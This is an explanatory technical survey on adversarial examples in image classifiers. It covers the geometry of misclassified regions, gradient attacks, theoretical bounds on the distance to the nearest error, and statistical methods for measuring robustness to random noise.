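# The practical risk of adversarial examples, given the size and accessibility of misclassified regions

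## Why the size of misclassified regions was thought to matter

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed set, such as "spam" or "not spam". Machine-learning classifiers learn to do this from labelled examples, and all of them get some inputs wrong. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar definition. In the best-known kind, an attacker takes a photograph that the model labels correctly and changes the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The model then returns a different label, often with high confidence. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported this in 2013 for deep neural networks, the layered models behind most image recognition, and researchers have disagreed ever since about how much it matters outside the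 laboratory.

Tabacof and Valle (2015) wrote in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* that adversarial images "deserve much less worry" if they are isolated or sit in very thin pockets than if they form large, compact regions. They were responding to an early sceptical view that adversarial images were isolated points that only a guided procedure with complete access to the model could reach. If that were right, nobody would hit such a point by accident, and few attackers would have the access to find one on purpose. Tabacof and Valle's own probing with random noise pointed to large regions.

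In KDnuggets' *Does Deep Learning Have Deep Flaws?* (2014), Ran Bi warned that although adversarial examples are rare, rare "does not mean never", and she asked readers to imagine them in security devices or banking systems. Zachary Lipton later argued in KDnuggets' *(Deep Learning’s Deep Flaws)’s Deep Flaws* that limited access to models reduces the risk. A spammer can send emails and see which ones Google's filter catches, he argued, but is unlikely ever to get hold of the filter itself and optimize against it.

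Goodfellow replied to Lipton in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, which listed both halves of the sceptical view as myths. He argued that attackers who cannot see a model can train their own, build adversarial examples against it and send those to the original model. Against the claim that misclassified images occupy only small pockets, he argued that most arbitrary points in the space of images are misclassified, and that one network he tested labelled roughly 70% of random noise samples as horses. This second argument is weaker than it looks because it concerns images of static, which may all be very far from a photograph of a car.

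### Images as points, and how an attack moves them

A greyscale image of two pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, is a point in a square, with one dimension for each pixel. A handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard test collection, has 28 × 28 pixels, so it is a point in 784 dimensions. The colour photographs in Tabacof and Valle's experiments had 146,523 dimensions. The input space is the set of all such points, and a model's error set is the part of that space where its label is wrong. A misclassified region is a connected piece of the error set. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) likewise describes each adversarial example as surrounded by a connected region. An isolated pocket is a misclassified region so small or thin that a slight random change to an input moves it out of the region.

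Distance in this space depends on the choice of norm, the rule for combining changes to individual pixels. The l2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. One change can be larger than another under the l2 norm but smaller under the l∞ norm. For example, shifting all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.1 gives an l2 distance of 2.8 and an l∞ distance of 0.1, while shifting one pixel by 0.9 gives a distance of 0.9 under both. The perturbation budget, usually written ε, is the largest change an attacker may make under the chosen norm. Adversarial robustness is the share of inputs that have no error within the budget. Researchers usually estimate it by attacking the model and counting the labels that stay correct, so a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is.

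The standard attack uses the model's loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. In the version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, projected gradient descent, the attacker repeats three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which each pixel should move to make the answer worse.
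2. Move every pixel a small distance α in that direction.
3. Project back into the budget: if any pixel has moved by more than ε from its original value, reset it to the limit.

In symbols, with x the original image, y its correct label and L the loss:

x(next) = Project[ x(now) + α · sign(∇L(x(now), y)) ]

If the loss for a two-pixel image (0.60, 0.40) rises when the first pixel brightens and the second darkens, one step with α = 0.06 gives (0.66, 0.34). A second step gives (0.72, 0.28), which changes each pixel by more than ε = 0.10, so the projection brings it back to (0.70, 0.30). The older fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size ε. Both methods are white-box attacks, which require full knowledge of the model, because they compute the gradient from its internals. A black-box attacker can only query the model one input at a time and look at the outputs.

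### Dense pockets or continuous regions

Szegedy and colleagues offered only an analogy for what they had found. They suggested that adversarial inputs have extremely low probability and yet are "dense (much like the rational numbers)", so that one lies near virtually every test image. Tanay and Griffin (2016), who quote this passage in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turned the analogy into a classifier. It sorts numbers into positive and negative, and is right about every irrational number and wrong about every fraction. The fractions have zero total volume, so a number drawn at random is irrational with probability one and the classifier passes any random test. Yet there are fractions arbitrarily close to every number.

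When a Carnegie Mellon reading group discussed "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks" in November 2014, Martin Azizyan remarked that a model could always be wrong on a dense subset without any effect on its average error. The presenter agreed and added "good luck proving that there is a countable dense subset of adversarial dogs", according to *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*. Tanay and Griffin similarly questioned why training would produce such an odd rule. Szegedy and colleagues had pointed to the strong non-linearity of deep networks but had not worked out a mechanism.

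In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) blamed the opposite property. They argued that networks behave too much like linear models, and that the output of a linear model with many inputs is easy to change. A linear model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves each of n pixels by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have average size m, the score changes by ε·m·n. The effect on the score therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the l∞ size of the change stays at ε.

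For example, suppose a linear classifier gives every pixel of a 784-pixel digit a weight of size 0.05, and each pixel may change by at most ε = 0.1. Shifting every pixel by 0.1 in the direction that lowers the score lowers it by 3.92. Random noise that shifts each pixel up or down by 0.1 typically moves the score by only about 0.14, because the shifts mostly cancel out. If the score is 1.0 above the threshold, an attacker can cross it with about a quarter of the allowed change, while random noise at full strength would cross it less than once in a trillion tries. The region past the threshold is everything on the far side of a flat boundary, not a small pocket.

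Goodfellow and colleagues supported this view by following a straight line from a digit in the direction given by the fast gradient sign method. The wrong labels occurred in continuous stretches of the line, "not in fine pockets". But this measures only one direction in a 784-dimensional space, and a region can be long in one direction and very thin in the rest. Their evidence from transfer, where an adversarial example made for one model also fools another, is stronger. Separately trained models would be unlikely to share errors that occurred only at very precise locations, yet when a deep network and a shallow linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial digit, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time.

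Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, first assumed that the blind spots were small. They tried to move adversarial digits out of them with random noise and blurring, but this only partly worked. For their convolutional network, a blur strong enough to correct more than half of the adversarial digits also raised the error on clean digits from 0.9% to 4.0%. They concluded that the blind spots are relatively large in volume and locally continuous. They inferred the volume from the observation that adversarial digits often stayed misclassified after noise was added.

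Later work has cast doubt on the linear explanation. Tanay and Griffin objected that a model's ordinary score grows with the number of pixels just as the change an attacker can make to it does, so the ratio between them stays constant. When they enlarged MNIST digits to 200 × 200 pixels, more than fifty times the original number, the change needed to fool a linear classifier looked no smaller. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reported that the path from an image to its adversarial version crosses many separate linear pieces of the network, more than a path in a random direction does. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) said there was still no consensus on the cause of adversarial examples.

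Images can withstand random noise even if adversarial examples don't lie in small pockets. In Tanay and Griffin's account, a continuous class boundary runs close to the data, and the adversarial examples lie just across it. In high dimensions, a random change rarely points straight at such a boundary, so even images close to it can withstand noise.

### Distance, volume, shape and stability

In this debate, "large" can refer to several different quantities, and the two-pixel square is enough to distinguish them. Suppose a correctly classified image lies at the square's centre, (0.5, 0.5), and the error set consists of a disc of radius 0.001 centred 0.01 away from the image and a strip along the right-hand edge where the first pixel exceeds 0.9.

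Distance to the nearest error is the smallest change to a correctly classified input that makes the model err. Here that distance is 0.009, to the disc; the strip is 0.4 away. Volume is the probability that an input drawn from a stated distribution falls in the error set, and it depends heavily on the distribution. If images are drawn evenly from the whole square, one in ten lands in the strip and about three in a million land in the disc. If they are drawn only from within 0.05 of the central image, by the l∞ norm, none land in the strip and about one in 3,200 lands in the disc. An attacker limited to changes of 0.05 can therefore reach the disc but not the strip, although the strip is more than 30,000 times larger.

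The same image fails the test of adversarial robustness, because some change within the budget causes an error. But its probabilistic robustness, the probability that the label stays correct under random changes within the budget, is about 99.97%.

Shape is how a region's volume is spread out. Stretching the disc into a vertical thread of the same area, from the bottom of the square to the top, raises the share of images within 0.05 of an error from about 1% to about 10%. Stability is the share of small random changes to an input that leave the model's label unchanged, whether that label is right or wrong. When both pixels are shifted at random by up to 0.005, an image at the centre of the disc keeps its wrong label about 3% of the time, while an image well inside the strip always keeps it.

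### How an input gets into the error set

An ordinary input can land in a misclassified region without an attacker's involvement. The chance of this depends only on the region's volume, weighted by how likely the system is to receive each input in normal use. The error rate on a fair test set estimates that chance. Tanay and Griffin's number classifier would never fail this way, even though it has errors right beside every input.

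An attacker without guidance can keep adding random noise to an image until a noisy copy is misclassified. The chance of success also depends on the volume of the misclassified regions, but only near the starting image and under the attacker's choice of noise. If a share p of the noisy copies is misclassified, the attacker needs 1/p tries on average, or about 3,200 for the disc. The Carnegie Mellon notes report that, on Szegedy and colleagues' digits, white noise with an average distortion of 0.1 left the network 51% accurate, while a designed distortion of 0.063 reduced accuracy to zero.

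Directed search, typically a gradient attack, hardly depends on the volume of the misclassified region. It needs an error within the perturbation budget and a slope in the loss that leads there. Mądry and colleagues started their attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They allowed that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist, but thought gradient methods would struggle to find them. An isolated speck with no slope leading to it would be hard for a gradient attack to find, so the ease with which these attacks succeed is some evidence that the errors they find are not the specks the sceptics describe.

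An adversarial example transfers between two models only if both misclassify it, so their misclassified regions must overlap. Tabacof and Valle reasoned that a dense region makes this more likely, because a second model with a slightly different boundary will still misclassify most of it. But the overlap also depends on how similar the models are, which can't be measured by studying only one of them. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) attributes this dependence to interference between features, which arises because networks represent more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions. In its synthetic experiments, the transfer rate rose from 5% to 98% as the models' arrangements of features became more alike. These experiments used toy models, and real pairs of models may behave differently.

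| Route | Distance | Volume | Shape | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | No direct role | Decisive, under the distribution of ordinary inputs | No direct role | Governs whether the error recurs on a near-identical input |
| Random trial | Sets how strong the noise must be | Decisive, under the attacker's noise | Only through its effect on volume | Matters if the input changes on its way to the model |
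| Directed search | Must be within the budget | Can be close to zero | The loss must slope towards the region | Matters if the input changes on its way to the model |
| Transfer | Must be within the budget on both models | No direct role | The region must overlap the other model's error set | Matters if the input changes on its way to the model |

Practical risk depends on two things besides the geometry of misclassified regions. The first is the attacker's action space, Gilmer and colleagues' term for the options open to a particular attacker, which here means the inputs the attacker can produce and submit. The second is system-level success, which means that a wrong label changes what the whole product does. The most famous adversarial example, a panda that a network classified as a gibbon, shows how much the action space can matter. Goodfellow explained that the change was made to the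 32-bit numbers fed directly to the network and was too small to alter the 8-bit version of the picture used for publication. For an attacker who could upload only 8-bit images, the altered picture would have been identical to the original.

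## What geometry proves about small error sets and their distance

A small misclassified region can be a more serious threat than Tabacof and Valle argue, because in a space with thousands of dimensions, a region that random noise almost never enters can still lie very close to the original image. Several theorems make this geometric claim precise, under different assumptions about the model and the images.

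### From an error rate to a distance

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, ask how close the nearest error should be if a model misclassifies a known share of noisy images. They add Gaussian noise to an image that the model labels correctly, changing each pixel value by an independent random amount drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The share of noisy copies that the model misclassifies, μ, is the volume of the error set under this noise. If the model is linear, its boundary is a flat plane and the error set is a half-space, which is everything on the far side of that plane.

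Only the part of the noise that points straight at the plane now matters. Gaussian noise has the same standard deviation in every direction, so this part is a single random number with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. A noisy copy crosses the plane when that number exceeds d, the distance from the image to the plane. If Φ(t) is the probability that a bell-curve number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t, then

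μ = Φ(−d/σ)

and solving for d gives the half-space formula:

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

In Ford and colleagues' example, σ is 0.1 and μ is 1%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, the nearest error lies 0.23 from the image. The noisy copies are much farther out, because small changes to n pixel values add up to a typical distance of σ√n. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 × 32 colour photographs, has 3,072 pixel values, so a typical noisy copy lies 5.54 from the original. That is 24 times the distance to the nearest error, but the noise is almost never in the direction of an error.

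| Error rate in noise (σ = 0.1) | Distance to the nearest error | Typical noisy copy (5.54) compared with that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 | 24 times as far |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 | 12 times as far |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 | 9 times as far |

Cutting the error rate from one in a hundred to one in a million only doubles the distance. At one in a billion, an attacker who relied on random noise would need a billion tries on average, yet the nearest error is still only 0.60 away. A small volume therefore gives a linear model little protection from an attacker who can compute the right direction. (Randomized smoothing, a defence that takes a vote over noisy copies of an input, uses the same formula.)

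Real networks aren't linear, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on networks for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the model misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. Some networks were trained on clean images, some on noisy ones, and one CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples. Most results were close to the half-space prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted. These results are medians over groups of 50 images, so the prediction could still be far off for single images.

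An ImageNet photograph of a panda shows such a miss. At σ = 0.08, the model labelled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula predicted the nearest poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. But an attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at only 0.024, labelled "indri" (a kind of lemur). A half-space that close would contain about 38% of the noisy copies. Either the model often labelled noisy copies "indri", or the indri region was much narrower than a half-space.

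Ford and colleagues also drew flat slices through image space. In typical slices, an error found by adding noise and one found by attack lay in the same connected region, though other slices looked more complicated. One slice joined an adversarial image to an ordinary misclassified test photograph, both labeled "elephant".

### A bound that holds for any model

The half-space formula gives the distance from the clean image to the nearest error when the boundary is flat. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Christer Borell published in 1975, covers boundaries of any shape, but it bounds the distance from the noisy copies instead. If the error rate μ is below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ), the same expression as before. At σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, at least half of the noisy copies therefore lie within 0.23 of an error.

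The proof starts by expanding the error set to include every point within a distance ε of it. A half-space grows the least under this expansion among all sets that contain the same share of the noise. Its share rises from μ to Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ), which reaches one half when ε is −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ). A set of any other shape reaches one half at that ε or a smaller one.

The inequality does not directly limit how far the clean image is from an error. For example, a model could be right about everything within 5.71 of the clean image and wrong about everything beyond. About 1% of the noisy copies in the CIFAR-10 example land beyond 5.71, so μ is 1%, but the clean image is 5.71 from the nearest error. A typical noisy copy is 5.54 from the clean image, so it is only 0.17 from an error, as the inequality requires.

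For each test image, Ford and colleagues took 1,000 noisy copies and estimated the median distance from them to the nearest error. For all five of their models, this distance was close to the maximum that the inequality allows. That counts against errors being scattered in small, isolated regions, which would lie closer to the noisy copies than a half-space of the same volume. However, the gradient search could have missed tiny error regions that no gradient leads to.

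The error rate in noise was also a useful check on defences. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that later attacks had broken, including JPEG compression and random resizing, and none reduced errors in Gaussian noise. The defences had stopped gradient attacks from finding errors without removing the errors.

But a network's accuracy in noise does not always match its resistance to attacks. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network resists small l∞ changes, yet its accuracy in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Ford and colleagues note that this network appears to threshold the pixels, which violates the assumption that the decision boundary is nearly flat.

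### Why nearness does not imply volume

Under Gaussian noise, a known volume of errors limits how far away they can be. The reverse inference fails, as it did for Tanay and Griffin's number classifier, and it can also fail when the error regions have some volume. Suppose the two-pixel square has a tiny disc of errors at every point of a grid with spacing 0.01. No image is more than 0.0071 from an error. If each disc has a radius of 0.00001, the errors fill about three millionths of the square. Shrinking the radius tenfold cuts that to three hundred-millionths and leaves the distances almost unchanged. An experimenter who finds an adversarial example beside every test image therefore can't infer anything from this about the volume of the error set.

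A trained network's errors can also be extremely rare yet close to typical inputs. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), also known as "Adversarial Spheres", Gilmer, Metz and colleagues gave a network the artificial task of telling apart points on two spheres in 500 dimensions. The spheres had the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million random test points. Yet a gradient attack restricted to the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

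Gilmer and colleagues proved that this closeness follows from the error rate. For a model that misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most roughly

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

On a sphere in 500 dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for one in ten million. The error set with the greatest average distance is a cap around one pole. In high dimensions most of the sphere's surface lies close to the equator, so even a cap with 1% of the surface must extend almost to the equator. The researchers trained 60 networks of three designs on different amounts of data, and wherever they could measure the error rate, the average distances were close to this limit.

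The theorem applies only to models that make some errors, so it does not make adversarial examples inevitable. A simpler network, suited to the shape of the task, made no errors at all when trained on unlimited data. When trained on only a million points, it made no errors on 20 million test points, but adversarial examples still existed. When the researchers repeated the original experiment in fewer than 100 dimensions, their attack found no errors, though it may have missed some.

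Handwritten digits fit the theorem less well. They vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, so a plane that cuts off a small share of them can lie either far from most digits or close to them. Gilmer and colleagues built one half-space that held 1% of MNIST digits and lay 6.59 from a digit on average. Another held only 0.01% of them but lay 0.084 away on average. An ordinary network they trained misclassified 0.7% of digits, and its errors lay 1.3 away on average, about a fifth of the first half-space's distance at a similar error rate. Errors on real data can therefore be both rare and distant, even if training doesn't produce such errors.

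### Inevitability theorems and real photographs

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a bound that doesn't depend on the model's error rate. The images lie in a cube with one dimension for each of the n pixel values. The theorem assumes that the classifier assigns at most half of the cube to the class in question. It also assumes that the density of the class never exceeds a limit U, where U = 1 would mean that its images are spread evenly over the cube. A random image from the class is then either misclassified already or within l2 distance ε of a point with a different label, with probability at least

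1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) corrected a slip in the published statement, and the exponent here follows that correction. The proof again expands a set, this time the points that the classifier assigns to other classes. These points fill at least half of the cube, and almost every point of a high-dimensional cube lies within ε of a set that large. Only a tiny part of the cube is farther than ε from them, and a class with limited density can't have many of its images there.

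This argument covers even a perfect classifier, but the altered image would then really belong to another class, so its new label would be correct. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) derives bounds for every classifier in a different way. If an attacker is allowed to make changes large enough to turn an image of one class into an image of another, any classifier must get one of the two wrong. How much this matters depends on how close images of different classes are to each other.

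Similarly, Shafahi and colleagues' theorem depends heavily on the density limit U. Colour photographs of 224 × 224 pixels have 150,528 dimensions. If a class of them filled the cube evenly and ε were 10, as in the paper's illustrations, the chance that one of its images was safe would be at most about 10⁻¹³⁸. But if no pixel value in the class exceeds 0.99, the class occupies at most 0.99 to the power of 150,528 of the cube, or about 10⁻⁶⁵⁷. U must then be at least 10⁶⁵⁷, which raises the theorem's upper bound on that chance above 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

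*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) raises a related objection. Such proofs rely on most points in a high-dimensional blob lying near its edge, and they fail if natural images all lie near the centre. Shafahi and colleagues themselves blamed the distribution of the data more than the number of dimensions. They also noted that their bound is weak for the l∞ norm, which laboratory attackers commonly use.

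Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, tested how much vulnerability this kind of geometry makes unavoidable on real image datasets. They searched for an error set that contained a required share of the images but was within the perturbation budget of as few others as possible. They built such sets by covering the densest clusters of images with boxes and treating everything outside the boxes as an error. On CIFAR-10, with an l∞ budget of 8/255, they found an error set that contained 5.94% of test images and was within the budget of only 18.13%.

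Mahloujifar and colleagues compared the error sets they found with the errors of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which misclassified 12.70% of clean images and 52.96% of attacked ones. They found an error set containing 14.22% of the images, with 29.21% either in the set or close enough for an attack to move them into it. Geometry can therefore account for an adversarial error rate of at most about 29% at that level of ordinary error, and the network's other 24 percentage points need another explanation. On MNIST the gap was much smaller, at 8.28% for the error set and 10.70% for the network. Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that geometry is "not the sole reason" for the vulnerability of existing classifiers. But they showed only that better error sets exist, and training may be unable to produce a classifier that has one.

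Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues ran a similar check on larger images. They drew a box around the images of each class and measured how its volume changed with resolution. In a collection of seed photographs, the average class box had a volume of about e^(−0.80n) at 32 × 32 pixels and e^(−2.91n) at 96 × 96. With boxes that small, Shafahi and colleagues' theorem would guarantee adversarial examples only if an attacker could change each pixel by about half the brightness range or more. The volumes are approximate because the sample was enlarged with flipped, rotated and otherwise altered copies, but the theorem is still far from guaranteeing adversarial examples with small changes.

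Even so, the attacks needed smaller changes per pixel as the images grew. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks on two collections of photographs and one of AI-generated pictures, with each image reduced to sizes from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels. For the most robust network at each size, the mean squared change per pixel needed for a 90% success rate fell by a factor of about 6 in one collection and more than 20 in another. Forcing a particular wrong label took a larger change than causing any error, but the difference shrank as the images grew.

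Whether errors are closer or farther away in larger images depends on how distance is measured. A 400 × 400 image has 39 times as many pixel values as a 64 × 64 one, so the total change can grow while the change to each pixel shrinks. For the most robust networks on the food photographs, the figures correspond to an l2 (straight-line) distance that rose from about 2.0 to 5.2, while the change to each pixel became fainter. The change per pixel is probably closer to what a person would notice. The researchers left open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

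### Why random tests can miss nearby errors

In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) studied models that withstand large random noise but are easy to attack. For each image, they used a gradient attack to find an adversarial change, then tried 2,000 random changes with l2 sizes up to 2, 5 or 10 times that of the adversarial one. For the three smaller collections, they trained networks to tell two classes apart, and the figures are medians over pairs of classes.

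| Test images | Share open to the attack | Of those, share misclassified after any of 2,000 random changes, up to 2 times the adversarial size | Up to 5 times | Up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 network | 94.2% | not measured | not measured | 2.5% |
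| ImageNet, VGG19 network | 97.1% | not measured | not measured | 1.4% |

Sutton and colleagues proved that the chance of random noise of a given size pushing an image across a flat boundary a fixed distance away shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. By the half-space formula, in 3,072 dimensions, noise twice as large as the distance to the nearest error would cross the boundary less than once in 10¹⁶⁸ tries, and noise ten times as large as that distance would cross it about once in 67 million. The CIFAR-10 networks failed much more often than that at ten times the distance, so either their boundaries bend towards the images or the attack overestimated the shortest distance.

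These results seem to conflict with those of Ford and colleagues, who used errors in noise to predict adversarial examples, but the two groups used noise of very different sizes. With a flat boundary, noise must reach 24 times as far as the nearest error to produce a 1% error rate in 3,072 dimensions, and 167 times as far for a 224 × 224 colour photograph. A tester who keeps the noise within the attacker's perturbation limit will almost never see an error, even on an image that an attacker could easily get misclassified. Much larger noise can reveal the vulnerability if the error set is roughly a half-space.

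Sutton and colleagues also described a case in which the gap disappears. If typical images get closer to a flat boundary as the number of dimensions grows, random noise keeps pushing them across it at a steady rate, and the model would fail visibly in ordinary testing. When the images are a modest distance from the boundary, the model looks stable but is still open to attack.

Ford and colleagues found that training on noisy images moderately improved resistance to attack, but in Sutton and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments it made little difference to the attacks and greatly reduced accuracy.

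### From a nearby error to a usable one

None of these theorems measures how hard it is to find the error. Finding it is easy when the boundary is flat, because the gradient points straight at the boundary, and Sutton and colleagues proved that gradient attacks work in their models. But the isoperimetric inequality also covers error sets with no gradient leading to them. Gilmer and colleagues note that finding the nearest error is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. In practice, attackers settle for any error within their budget.

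Even when an error lies close to an image, an attacker may not be able to deliver it in an ordinary 8-bit image file. In the CIFAR-10 example, an l2 distance of 0.23 spread evenly over 3,072 pixel values changes each value by about one brightness level out of 255, which such a file can barely record. The panda's nearest known error was 0.024 away in more than 150,000 dimensions. Spread evenly, that is less than a fiftieth of a brightness level per value, and saving the picture as an 8-bit file would erase it, like the change to Goodfellow's panda. If the original is also 8-bit, the file could hold a change that small only by altering at most 37 values by one level each, and no theorem here guarantees that the model misclassifies any such picture.

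## Measurements of how much of a neighbourhood is misclassified

To get a bound on distance from the geometric theorems, researchers first have to measure the model's error rate in noise. The basic procedure is to apply many random changes, drawn from a chosen distribution, to an image the model classifies correctly, and count how often the model mislabels the result. This works well for common errors but badly for very rare ones.

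### The failure probability

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, gave the quantity a general definition. The tester chooses an input model p, which is a distribution of changed inputs, and a function s that is zero or higher whenever the model fails. For an image classifier, s(x) is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class. The failure probability is

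I = P( s(X) ≥ 0 ), with X drawn from p

and probabilistic robustness is 1 − I. If p spreads X evenly over the perturbation budget, I is the share of the budget's volume that the model misclassifies. A network's scores change continuously with the pixels, so any clear error has at least a little misclassified volume around it. I can therefore be exactly zero only if the budget contains no clear error, which is what formal verification tries to prove.

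The input model can also describe inputs other than a photograph with added noise. In one of Webb and colleagues' examples, a network steers an unmanned aircraft away from a second aircraft. The input X describes the positions, directions and speeds of the two aircraft, and a failure is a steering decision that leads to a collision.

The simplest estimate of I is the share of n random draws that the model misclassifies. If it misclassifies none, the true rate p may still be above zero, because the chance of seeing no errors in n draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n. A hundred draws without an error therefore show only that the error rate is probably below 3%, and lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million error-free draws for every image. By the same rule, the 20 million error-free test points in Gilmer and colleagues'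 sphere experiment give a 95% upper bound of about one in 6.7 million on that network's error rate.

### Splitting a tiny probability into larger ones

For rare failures, Webb and colleagues adapted multi-level splitting, a method that dates from 1951. It replaces one tiny probability with a product of larger ones, each easy to estimate. Instead of waiting for a random change to cause an error, the tester finds the changes that come closest to causing one, looks for worse changes near those, and keeps track of how rare each stage is. With 1,000 points and a rule that keeps the top tenth, it works like this:

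1. Draw 1,000 random changes and compute s for each. Suppose the highest 100 values are all −9 or above. The first level is then −9, and the first factor is 100/1,000, or 0.1.
2. Discard the other 900 points and copy survivors at random until there are 1,000 again.
3. Move each copy by a series of small random steps, rejecting any step that leaves the budget or takes s below −9. The copies spread out into a fresh sample of the changes that reach the first level.
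4. Take the top 100 of the new sample. If their lowest value is −7, the second level is −7 and the second factor is again 0.1, because a tenth of the changes that reach −9 also reach −7.
5. Repeat until at least 100 of the points have s at zero or above. The last factor is the share of points that do.

Suppose six rounds each give a factor of 0.1, and in the seventh round 250 of the 1,000 points are errors. The estimate is

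I ≈ 0.1⁶ × 0.25 = 0.00000025

or one in four million. If each copy takes 20 steps between rounds, the whole procedure runs the network about 121,000 times. Plain sampling would need four million runs on average to see a single error, and hundreds of millions to estimate the rate with any precision.

If there are no errors to find, the levels approach zero without reaching it, and the original algorithm never stops. Webb and colleagues therefore made it stop and return zero once the running product falls below a chosen probability. Any error the algorithm finds proves that the network can fail, but a result of zero is only statistical evidence that it can't.

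The method also depends on s rising as inputs get closer to an error. If a tiny pocket of errors were surrounded by confidently correct labels, s would not be noticeably higher near it at the earlier levels, and all 1,000 points could move towards higher values of s elsewhere. Gradient attacks can miss such pockets for much the same reason. Unlike them, splitting needs only the model's scores, and it also produces a collection of misclassified inputs. An attacker who could see the scores could use splitting too, so even with an error rate of one in four million, an attacker may need fewer than four million tries.

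### High robustness to noise, none to attack

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used plain sampling in *PRBench*, a benchmark covering 229 trained networks, seven image collections and ten network designs. For each test image that a network labelled correctly, they drew 100 random changes and recorded how many left the label correct.

Their main example is a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10. It labels 94.85% of clean test images correctly. When every pixel value of those images shifts by a random amount of up to 0.03, the network keeps the right label 97.64% of the time. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of several strong attacks, its accuracy is 0.0%. Every image therefore has an error within the attack's range, but on average only 2.36% of the random changes cause one.

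The comparison is fair only if the noise and the attack have the same budget. The noise radius, written as 0.03, is 8/255, or about eight brightness levels. Zhang and colleagues also used 8/255 for adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Their evaluation settings don't give a budget for the test attacks, but it was presumably the same. Their adversarially trained ResNet-18 kept 46.34% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to the 47% that Mądry and colleagues' network kept when attacked within 8/255.

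The average of 97.64% hides large differences between images. PRBench also reports the share of correctly classified images that keep their label under at least a given proportion of the random changes:

| Label kept under at least | Share of correctly classified images |
|---|---|
| 90% of random changes | 95.04% |
| 95% of random changes | 93.48% |
| 99% of random changes | 89.82% |

The 89.82% of images in the last row each have an error rate of at most 1%, so together they account for at most 0.90 of the 2.36 percentage points of error. At least 62% of the misclassified volume therefore lies around the other tenth of the images, whose average error rate is at least 14%. The misclassified share of the neighbourhood is very small for most images, but AutoAttack still finds it every time.

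With only 100 draws per image, the results for individual images are rough. An image with a true error rate of 3% would still pass the 99% test about one time in five. The overall average is much more precise because it is calculated from almost 950,000 noisy images.

Because errors are concentrated around a small share of images, even an attacker who only tries random noise benefits from choosing the starting image. About 5% of the correctly classified images have an error rate above 10%. An attacker who can recognise and use one of these needs fewer than ten tries on average. If the attacker must alter a particular image, the error rate will usually be 1% or less, so success will take at least a hundred tries on average.

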